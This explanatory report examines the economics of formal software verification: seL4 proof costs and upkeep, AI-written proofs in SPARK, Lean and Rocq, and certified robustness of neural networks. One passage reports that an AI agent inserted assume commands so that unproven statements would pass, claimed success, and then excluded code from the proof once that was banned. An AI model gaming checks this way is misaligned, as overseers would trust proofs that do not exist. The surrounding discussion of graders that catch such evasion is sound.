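A proof should grow faster than the system it covers, because someone must check every operation against every invariant. A system with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 combinations to check. With 20 of each, there are 400. Effort should grow in the same way, because Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found that person-weeks of work rise in proportion to lines of proof.

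The formula is much less useful for quoting a price. The good fits depend on an adjusted measure of $x$ that ignores any concept whose definition the proof never uses, and nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. The curves account for 69% to 94% of the variation in proof size within each project with this measure, but 15% to 85% with the measure available in advance, and in the worst case the curve bends slightly the wrong way. The 15,018 results also overlap heavily, because a supporting proof counts towards every result that uses it, so they provide less independent evidence than 15,018 separate results would.

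Blanchette and colleagues, including Matichuk, tried the same analysis on a public archive of 215 proof projects. For about half of them, the curve explained less than 50% of the variation or there were too few results to fit one. The curve fitted software verification projects best, but the coefficient of $x^2$ ranged from 0.07 to 21.29 among the best-fitting projects. They concluded that nobody can estimate the size of a proof from this measure alone.

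Heiser's table also gives mixed support for the idea that proof length grows with the square of specification length. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, which would imply a proof 8.3 times as long, and its proof is actually 6.9 times as long. But seL4's specification is 3.5 times as long as CertiKOS's, which would imply a proof 12 times as long, and its proof is actually 1.7 times as long. The safest conclusion is that proofs of tightly connected software grow faster than the specification, at a rate that differs greatly between projects.

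If the cost of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size, narrow tools have an advantage, as do makers who can divide a product into independent parts. Heiser points out that splitting a system into ten equal modules would then cut the cost to a tenth. He calls this calculation vastly oversimplified, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and someone must also prove that the modules work together. He doubts that splitting would help seL4, in which almost everything depends on everything else.

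### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of the code, so when the seL4 team changed the kernel, it also had to repair every part of the proof the change affected. Klein and colleagues give several examples.

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed improvement | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New operation combining existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
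| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | not recorded | about 1 person-year |

Adding the reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel creates a reply permission when one program calls another and deletes it after the reply. Much of the existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and the new feature broke some of them. The team had to change those conditions and prove them again for the whole kernel.

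Proof maintenance like this hurts fast-changing products most. A product that needed one such change every quarter would keep four proof engineers busy full time just to stay verified. With only one engineer, the backlog would grow by nine person-months every quarter. An unverified rival could release each change as soon as it passed its tests, so maintaining proofs adds to the verified product's delay as well as its fixed cost.

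The seL4 team dealt with this by trying out changes in an experimental version and moving them into the verified one only after talking to the people who would have to repair the proof. As a result, the verified kernel lagged behind the experimental one, and in 2014 two changes meant to shorten the kernel's slowest responses had still not been verified. A third, a scheduler redesign that introduced the invariant about the ready queue, had taken nine person-months to verify.

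An automatic system saved the team work by rechecking all the proofs after every change and showing which parts needed repair. Klein and colleagues also note that the team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, a frequent reason for changing ordinary software.

The amount of verification work depends on the kind of verified AI tool. If the proof is about a neural network, the maker has to verify the network again each time it is retrained, whereas the maker of a tool that checks an AI's outputs can replace the AI without changing the specification or the checker.

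### The shortage of experts

Kleppmann writes that these proofs required PhD-level training and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write them, which he calls a "wild guess". Klein and colleagues estimated that a repeat of seL4 would take six person-years. At that rate, if there were 300 such people and they all worked full time, they could verify about 50 similar kernels a year, or roughly 435,000 lines of C.

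Blanchette and colleagues studied the archive of proofs written in Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4. In the archive's first 11 years, 158 people contributed, and five of them wrote about a third of its million lines. The total number of experts was larger, because there are other proof assistants and many Isabelle users never publish in the archive. But many of the contributors were working on mathematics or theory and had no products to verify.

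A company could not quickly fix a shortage of proof experts by offering higher pay, since training a new one took years. One engineer, working part time for seven months, verified seL4's most important speed improvement. If that engineer had left, the company would have struggled to find a replacement, and without one the proof would soon have stopped matching the code.

### Whether verification saved money

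The seL4 team claimed that their approach cost less than conventional certification. The industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria was \$1,000 per line of code, or \$8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. seL4's \$362 per line comes to about \$3.1 million. Klein and colleagues argue that their proof gives more assurance than even the highest level requires, because that level does not demand a formal link between the design and the code.

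Earlier versions of the claim were far too strong. The team's 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as \$10,000 per line, which Klein and colleagues later called an embarrassing typo. Slides by Heiser (2009) compared a certification cost of \$87 million with \$6 million for seL4, a ratio of more than 14. With the correct rule of thumb and the same \$6 million, the ratio is about 1.5. The corrected comparison is still between a research group's own costs and a rough industry average for certification, which also includes the cost of documents and outside evaluators. The comparison matters only to buyers who would otherwise pay for certification.

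Nobody built an unverified version of seL4, so its cost can only be compared with that of different, ordinary kernels. The closest is Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that university researchers wrote in similar circumstances. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost two to three times as much, excluding the one-off investment in tools. The ratio depends heavily on what seL4 is compared with. Repeating seL4 would take an estimated 8 person-years, a third more than the 6 that Pistachio took and twice the 4 that a standard cost-estimating program gives for conventional development. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list recalled Andrew Tanenbaum allowing about one person-year for a simple teaching kernel, which would make seL4 eight times as much work. The same contributor thought it meaningless to compare verified software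 with software of much lower quality.

Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took only 2.2 person-years, well below both the estimate of 4 and Pistachio's 6. They credit the Haskell prototype for the saving and recommend prototyping this way even to teams that don't plan to verify anything. Some of the saving may come from the accounting, because the verifiers found most of the known defects and their time counts as proof effort. In any case, the saving is much smaller than the 11 person-years the proof took.

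A proof does not always remove the work of certification either. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had qualified for compiling the software of a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, a maker of critical flight software could count its use of CompCert towards the evidence regulators require. The qualification was additional to the proof, and the project called it "a huge effort".

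*Usability of AutoProof* recounts that the US National Security Agency commissioned a system called Tokeneer to prove that developers could build secure systems rigorously and cost-effectively. The agency published the results, and researchers have since used Tokeneer to try out other verification tools. But a sponsor who wants to show that a method is affordable will probably choose a suitable project and a skilled team, so even a good result would be a poor guide to what an ordinary company would pay.

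The same problem affects the whole record, because teams that finish a proof are the most likely to publish how much work it took. Klein and colleagues list several projects that did not finish. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. Much later, the Verisoft-XT project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, then gave up and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor. Before AI could help, a company deciding whether to verify a product would have had to allow for the chance of spending years on a proof and never completing it.

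## What proofs written by AI cost

Working by hand, the specialists behind seL4 and CompCert each wrote 12,500 to 15,000 lines of proof a year. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote about 180 million lines in one study of 123 software libraries. The line counts exaggerate the change because AI-written proofs can be very long-winded, but the human time a proof takes has also fallen steeply. Much of the remaining time goes into deciding what to prove.

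### How an AI model writes a proof

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes the process in detail. He works for secunet, a German security company, and used AI agents (models that can edit files and run programs on their own) to write encryption and networking software in SPARK. SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns each program into a list of small statements to prove. The work goes round in a loop:

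1. The agent takes a published standard or a plain-language description and writes tests from it.
2. It writes the formal conditions that each part of the program must meet, then the code and the loop invariants.
3. It compiles the program and runs the tests, and GNATprove tries to prove every statement on the list.
4. For each statement still unproven, the agent looks for the cause, which may be a bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover.
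5. It tries cheap repairs first, such as a stronger invariant, and gives the prover more computing time only if those fail. Then it returns to step 3.

A human supervisor chose between the agent's suggestions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code and no proofs.

The checker rejects any nonsense the model makes up, as Kleppmann points out, so a wrong proof costs only the money spent on it. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a valid proof is $c/p$. At \$2 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is \$40. (This treats the attempts as independent, although error messages should make later ones better.)

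Retrying until a program passes its tests is riskier than retrying until its proof passes a sound checker. Suppose 5% of attempts produce a correct program and another 1% produce a wrong program that passes the tests. The first program to pass then has a one in six chance of being wrong. On a harder job, where only 0.5% of attempts are correct and 1% are still wrong but pass, the chance rises to two in three. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so it never lets through a program that violates its specification. A harder job then costs more because it takes more attempts, but it is no riskier.

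Checkers can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions that a bug that summer in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, to pass. One protection is to run a proof through several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of Lean's kernel, the small part that does the checking, exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Checking is also quick for proofs that nobody could read. When an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

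Even a sound proof checker doesn't stop an AI agent from changing what has to be proved. When Philipp's agent could not prove some statements about ML-KEM, an encryption scheme, it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A reviewer noticed, and a new rule banned this. The agent then excluded stretches of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban that outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person still has to look for this kind of evasion, though some projects can automate the search. For *lf-lean*, the verification company Theorem had AI translate the formal statements in a textbook from one proof assistant to another, and used a grader that rejected any proof that changed the statement or relied on unsupported assumptions.

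The loop also needs a spending limit, because repeated failure doesn't show that a statement is false. Philipp briefly had an agent try to prove P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science, but abandoned the attempt because no check could measure progress. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) gave each agent a small budget and required it to stop and report failure when the budget ran out.

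### How often the models succeed

The 2025 benchmark that introduced the term "vericoding" gave models a formal specification and counted a success when the verifier accepted the model's program and proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Lean leaves more of the proof steps to the author than Dafny does, which probably explains part of the difference. These rates are now out of date, and they come from a time when larger jobs still needed expert guidance. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the formal-methods company Galois found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex steps alone but needed him as a "project manager".

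By May 2026 models were also good at writing specifications for small problems. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of Lean tasks. They judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed CLEVER's own check, which compares them with reference specifications. CLEVER did not accept the other 17.5%, which the researchers considered defensible, so people can disagree about what even a short program should do.

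Models succeed far less often as the parts of a job depend more on one another. The textbook in Theorem's project contains 1,276 statements, and over 90% of them depend on earlier ones. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. At that rate, a thousand successes with one dependency would fall to one or two with seven. Theorem saw no successes with more than nine dependencies.

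Theorem solved this by splitting up the job. It gave the model the earlier statements, already translated and verified, so that the model had only one new piece to handle, and the proof assistant checked that the pieces fit together. The models then completed 97% of the statements without help. Software that divides cleanly into parts should therefore benefit most from AI-written proofs, as Heiser argued for human-written ones, and a kernel like seL4 should benefit less.

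### How much human time the proofs take

Besides Philipp and Theorem, two others have reported how long people spent on AI-assisted proofs. Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code to prove that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of every program. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct describes using Claude to formalise the proofs in one of its research papers.

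| Work | Time with AI | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme (Philipp) | about 6 hours of supervision | about 6 weeks for a junior developer |
| One compiler step (Paraskevopoulou) | 94.5 hours | several months for a related step |
| Textbook translation (Theorem) | about 15 hours of human work | 2.75 person-years, by Theorem's estimate |
| Research paper (Succinct) | 1–2 times as long as writing the paper | commonly 10 times as long |

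The people who did the work made all four comparisons, and none was controlled. The reported savings in human time from using AI are all large, but they range from about fivefold to several hundredfold.

Philipp's abstract reports a 20- to 40-fold reduction in supervision time. The upper figure comes from FrodoKEM alone, where six weeks of work (about 240 hours) is divided by 6 hours of supervision. Including review and the time spent building the agent's instruction file lowers it to about 20. He calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer would presumably have needed less than six weeks, which would narrow the gap.

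Philipp also reports that FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and a prototype of the SSH remote-login protocol together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model charges. At an assumed €100 an hour, supervision would cost €1,600, or more than 90% of the total. Reducing supervision would therefore save far more than using cheaper models. He says agents later completed several modules in a single, largely unattended run.

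The price is low partly because the proofs establish relatively little. For FrodoKEM, GNATprove proved that the program will not overflow a number, read outside an array or use a value before setting it, but not that it encrypts correctly. The full collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proven statements, but full correctness proofs cover mainly its hash functions, the AES cipher, one key-exchange function and a data structure whose specification a person wrote. Philipp published the code and proofs, so outsiders can rerun them, but they can't check his hours in the same way.

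Two defects remained despite the proofs. The agent's FrodoKEM code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The agent's SSH prototype swapped two inputs when deriving the encryption keys. GNATprove had proven every statement in both programs, but none of those statements covered the properties these defects violated. Test data with known answers exposed the first defect. The second appeared when the prototype exchanged encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A maker who buys cheap proofs of this kind therefore still has to pay for tests.

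Paraskevopoulou's case is better evidence about difficult proofs, because her theorem covers the full behaviour of the compiler step. Claude wrote about 6,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), and no person wrote any of the proof. But experts had already spent several months verifying a closely related step, and she gave Claude their 4,200-line proof as a template. The saving could be smaller for a proof with no close precedent.

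Theorem's claim of a 350-fold speed-up is the least certain. The 15 hours cover the time people spent on the six statements that were holding up the last 3%, but not the work of building the translation and grading tools. The baseline is an estimate of three person-months to translate the textbook and 2.5 person-years to prove the translations correct. The second figure is close to what the book's 6,000 lines would take at 2,558 lines per person-year, the median that Theorem calculates from landmark projects such as seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, so it may be a poor guide to how long a textbook would take.

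### Proofs about existing libraries

Anthropic and Theorem later worked together on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers the 123 libraries from Smith's report. Its proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding vast numbers of generated inputs to open-source software through small test programs called entry points.

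EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected result of fuzz tests into a property to prove. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

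A typical AI-written proof has about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. That is more than three times as many as people wrote to verify all of seL4, and the proof establishes much less. The number of lines is a poor guide to cost when nobody has to write or read them.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks, but not what the computing cost. Another Anthropic project allows a rough estimate. According to Mereja, the company announced in September 2026 that Claude had turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic said this used about 6 billion output tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge), or about 460 per line. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would need about 280 million tokens, which would cost \$7,000 at an assumed price of \$25 per million.

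The true figure could be several times higher or lower. A mathematical proof in Lean and a proof about machine code in Rocq may need very different amounts of text per line, and the estimate excludes charges for the model's input. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects the cost to fall substantially as models improve and proofs are reused.

Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

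The guarantee has several gaps for a buyer. It covers programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, but most servers and phones use processors with different instructions. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified mathematical model of Linux. A library that returns wrong answers can still meet the specification, as long as it doesn't crash.

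The 239 entry points are also only the successes. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets Claude could not prove, and a company that relies on a particular library needs to know how likely that library is to be one of them. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic has invited independent verification. Outsiders can check the published proofs by running Rocq, but judging whether the model of Linux is accurate takes expert work.

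### Whether checking pays for itself

Hickey argues that verification now saves money, because one person can't read everything that several AI agents produce, and a proof checker lets the agents build on each other's work without anyone reading it. He directed five agents on evenings and weekends for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions, and read none of their proofs. The agents produced a verified compiler, a small program that runs several tasks at once, and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture.

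Hickey's main evidence is a log of errors. Over two weeks in July 2026, the system caught roughly 250 mistakes in the mathematical part of the project, and no incorrect proof got into the record. But the log includes out-of-date citations and measurements quoted too broadly, which a proof checker can't detect. Other agents caught some of the errors in review, and Hickey has classified only the first 78. The log shows that cross-checking helped, but not how much of the benefit came from proof.

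Nobody ran the same project with tests and AI reviewers in place of proofs, so there is no comparison to support the claimed saving. The proofs also cover only part of the design Hickey submitted on 10 August. Of the chip's 902 one-bit memory elements, 288 came from descriptions checked in Lean, and the other 614 came from ordinary hardware code written by the agents. Hickey specializes in formal methods and does not claim that other people would get the same results. His argument is most convincing for long projects in which agents build on one another's work and an early mistake would spread.

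### The cost of deciding what to prove

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that proofs are cheaper, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They cite a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formally describe some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run cannot yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the description and specification it starts from. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

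Succinct, a cryptography company, had the same experience. Most of its human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but for a full cryptographic protocol someone can have to review a thousand lines of Lean.

Specifications for ordinary software can be long too. By Heiser's count, seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code. A reviewer who reads the specification instead of the code still reads more than half as many lines, and may find them harder to follow.

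Hickey's method is meant to make this review easier. Before any work starts, he writes down the objective in ordinary language, an agent looks for contradictions and omissions, and he settles what he wants in a recorded interview. Afterwards the agents restate the specification in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version. A reader who relies on the simpler version may miss something the proof established, but won't believe anything it didn't. Hickey still has to judge for himself whether he asked for the right thing.

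Some jobs come with an almost ready-made specification. The OSS-Fuzz tests already defined failure as a crash or a failed check, so Anthropic could apply the same kind of property to all 239 entry points. In translation, the original program defines what the new one must do. Theorem wrote a tool that generates the specification for each translated statement, so people had to decide what counts as a correct translation only once, rather than separately for each of the 1,276 statements.

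That decision was difficult. The usual definition treats two things as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. Under that definition, all true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would pass as a translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem had to require the parts of each statement to correspond as well. An error in a shared definition would affect every job that uses it, but the cost of a careful expert review would also be spread over all of them.

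A C-to-Rust translator is thus close to the best case for a verified tool, while a new business application is much harder to verify. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups hope to verify software in hours or days, but that someone must first define how each application should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

### The gap that remains

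Easier proofs don't automatically make verified tools competitive, because AI has also reduced the work of writing unverified code. Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, the specifications took 0.5 and the proofs took 11, not counting the reusable tools. The table gives a rough calculation by applying different speed-ups to those figures. The 20-fold speed-up is the lower end of Philipp's range and the 350-fold one is Theorem's claim, but neither comes from software like seL4.

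| Assumed speed-up from AI | Unverified (person-years) | Verified (person-years) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| Code and proofs 20×, specifications unchanged | 0.11 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| Code 20×, proofs 350×, specifications unchanged | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Code, proofs and specifications 20× | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 6.2 |

If AI speeds up coding and proving equally but doesn't help with specifications, the verified kernel costs more than ten times as much as the unverified one, up from six times. But the absolute difference in cost, which the break-even condition depends on, falls by more than 90%. Specifications rise from 4% of this difference to almost half, and to nearly all of it with the 350-fold saving.

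The invented example with a \$2 million proof and 1,000 customers gives a similar result. If specification makes up 5% of the cost and stays the same, while the rest falls to a twentieth, the total drops to \$195,000, or \$195 per customer. The proof is worth \$750 to each buyer, so the verified tool wins as long as its performance penalty and delay cost each buyer less than \$555.

The benefit of a proof may be shrinking too, because AI has become better at finding bugs without one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, cases in which software breaks one of its own rules. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when it reviewed the source code with no other information. It found 20 when the researchers also told it which rule to check, and all 21 when it had the rule and wrote an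 informal argument that the code was correct, without using a proof checker.

A written rule is a small specification, so a company that has paid for good specifications can get much of their value from AI review without a proof. But once a specification exists, the proof costs less than the specification did, so the company has less reason to skip it.

The test probably overstates how well AI review works. The researchers chose known bugs and counted a bug as found if any of three runs found it. Some models had also memorised the older bugs during training. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found five. A reviewer also can't tell whether any bugs remain, which matters most when attackers are searching for them. But AI review is improving quickly. Working from source code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and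 Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Theorem argues that verified coding is catching up with unverified coding. It added results from four sets of verified programming tasks to a chart by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The verified tasks lie on a steeper curve, but that curve has only four points. The chart also counts only the time a person would need to write the programs, not the proofs. Theorem concedes that the chart slightly overstates progress because people work more slowly in languages suited to verification.

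Theorem's stronger argument is about review. If people have to read all the code that AI produces, their work grows with the amount of code, whereas they need to read one specification for a whole class of jobs only once. This favours the verified tool over a rival whose maker reviews everything. A maker who releases code after only tests and AI review avoids most of that work, and is harder to compete with.

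Proofs also need upkeep, even when the code doesn't change. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a SPARK program he had proven correct seven years earlier. The newest version of the prover could not complete the proof, although the code was still correct. He expected the repair to take several days of focused work and gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

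Anthropic's study is more direct evidence that AI can keep proofs up to date, since Claude proved the libraries again after repairing them. If that works on commercial products, most of the delay that used to follow each change will disappear. Some delay will remain, because a full GNATprove run on Philipp's collection takes hours. New features can also change what the program is supposed to do, and then someone has to revise the specification before an agent can start on the proof.

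## What verification does to speed, accuracy and coverage

Cheaper proofs reduce what a maker spends, but customers may still refuse a tool that is slower or less capable than its rival. This shortfall is the performance penalty in the break-even condition, and it takes a different form in each of the three kinds of verified AI tool. Verified code might run more slowly, a neural network with a proven property might make more mistakes, and a tool that checks an AI's outputs might reject requests that its rival would answer.

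### How fast verified code runs

A proof adds no work when the program runs, because verification finishes before the program is released. Verified code is slower only if its developers chose simpler methods because they were easier to prove correct. Developers have measured how much speed several well-known systems lost or gained.

| Verified system | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | GCC, a standard C compiler, at its first and second optimisation levels | programs 7% and 12% slower on average |
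| seL4 (2009) | OKL4, a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code | 224 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 |
| HACL\*, an encryption library (2017) | the fastest C code in two unverified libraries | about equal |
| HACL\* (2017) | the fastest hand-written assembly code | 1.1 to 5.7 times slower |
| s2n-bignum, Amazon's large-number arithmetic for encryption | Amazon's earlier code for RSA signatures on the same processor | 33% to 94% more signatures per second |
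| Amazon's authorization engine (2024) | the engine it replaced | three times as fast |

HACL\* shows the largest loss of speed, compared with assembly code that experts had tuned for particular processors. Fiat-Crypto, a program that generates code for encryption arithmetic together with its proof, matched the fastest known C code in 2019, according to its developers. Amazon went further with s2n-bignum by proving hand-tuned assembly code correct.

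In 2009 the seL4 team had written the fast code for passing messages but had not yet verified it, which one engineer later did. The penalty was therefore mostly a delay, during which customers had to choose between the fast code and the proven code.

A proof can also make a program faster, because it lets engineers use optimisations they would otherwise consider too risky. Suppose a program often divides whole numbers by 8. Shifting the binary digits three places to the right is quicker and gives the same answer for every number from zero up. But for −1, division in C gives 0 and the shift gives −1. Tests that use only positive numbers would miss this. A verifier would reject the shift unless it could prove that the number is never negative. With that proof, the engineer could safely use the shift.

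The same reasoning applies to whole systems. Amazon's authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion times a second, so a small change in its behaviour could lock out customers or let in intruders. Amazon's engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny and used proof to keep its behaviour the same as the old one's while they made it faster. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar observation that engineers working on distributed systems, in which many computers share a job, are willing to try bolder optimisations when they can check them formally.

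CompCert also reportedly cut the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, even though it lost to GCC on speed. Makers of flight software have often switched optimisation off, because a compiler bug could break code that inspectors had approved. CompCert therefore only had to beat unoptimised code, which it does easily. Whether a verified product is faster than its rival can depend on the market.

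All these comparisons come from people who built the systems, and Amazon compared its code with its own earlier versions, not a competitor's. The speed gains came from the optimisations, so a rival willing to take the risk could make the same changes without a proof. The CompCert and seL4 figures are old, but they do show that proven code can run about as fast as good unproven code, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, at least where someone can write the specification.

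People wrote or guided the proofs in all these cases. AI-written proofs should reduce the remaining penalty by letting makers verify more optimisations.

### Why a provable neural network makes more mistakes

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that this cannot happen for a particular image. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $f_j(x)$ the score the network gives to label $j$. The proof must show that

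$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i$$

Each $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\epsilon$ is 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it can have more than $10^{2147}$ altered versions, far too many to test.

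CIFAR-10, a standard set of images this size in ten categories, is the usual benchmark. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for networks trained to be provable:

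| Allowed change ($\epsilon$) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Provability therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 9 percentage points at the smaller setting and about 37 at the larger one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports another method with 35.8% certified accuracy at the larger setting, but only 53.7% ordinary accuracy.

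Much of the loss comes from how engineers train these networks. To make a network robust, they would ideally train it on the worst possible alteration of each image, but finding that alteration exactly is too hard. The leading methods instead use interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that contains every value each part of the network could produce but is often too wide. For example, suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and two parts of a network both output $x$. Their difference is always 0. But the method tracks only the two ranges and doesn't record that both values came from the same $x$, so it calculates that the difference could be anything from −2 to 2.

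Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how training uses these ranges. One leading method minimises

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{ver}} + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures the network's errors on the worst alterations an attack can find, and $L_{\text{ver}}$ measures the errors it would make if the calculated ranges were accurate. Because the ranges are too wide, $L_{\text{ver}}$ penalises the network for failures that could never happen as well as for real ones. The network can reduce this penalty by responding less to its input, but then it also loses detail that would help it tell a cat from a dog. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on provability.

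A maker can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by setting $\alpha$ to zero and training only against attacks. The resulting network resists attacks far better than an ordinary one, but it has few guarantees, and a stronger attack may still defeat it. Such networks are the most serious alternative to verified ones because they give the buyer some protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues point out that most earlier papers reported a single setting for each method, often tuned by hand. When they tuned all the methods in the same way, several older ones improved, and recent advances turned out to be much smaller than claimed, especially for larger values of $\epsilon$.

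The results for the wide network also show that a better network can have lower certified accuracy. At the smaller setting, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's images. If all of these are robust, the network's true robust accuracy is 74.6%, while the standard network's is at most 72.6%. Customers who compare certified accuracy would choose the standard network, although the wide one may be more accurate and more robust.

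Certified accuracy is also only an average over test images. A customer who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier again, which can take many minutes. The proof shows that small changes to the image won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is right.

### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The tools could not necessarily prove everything about it, and some of the questions allow changes to only a few of its 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers in the image-robustness test have at most 76,000 parameters each. Today's language models are also transformers, and one with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times larger. The vision transformers' makers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification possible, and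 the networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its number of inputs as well as its size. The competition includes networks with tens of millions of parameters but only two or five inputs, which leaves the verifier much less to search. This favours narrow tools such as controllers. One test uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 186 questions about whether a network obeys a given rule. When researchers first posed them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all of them within a limit of under two minutes per question. In 47 cases the network broke the rule, so a maker would still have had to repair it.

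The competition also had 60 image questions, 40 of them about the networks in the table above. The set was chosen to include many hard questions, and the best tool answered only 38 of the 60.

AI has begun to speed up work on the verifiers. Two developers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it finished a close second in the competition. But better verifiers mostly settle cases that would otherwise stay undecided, and they can't restore accuracy that a network lost in training.

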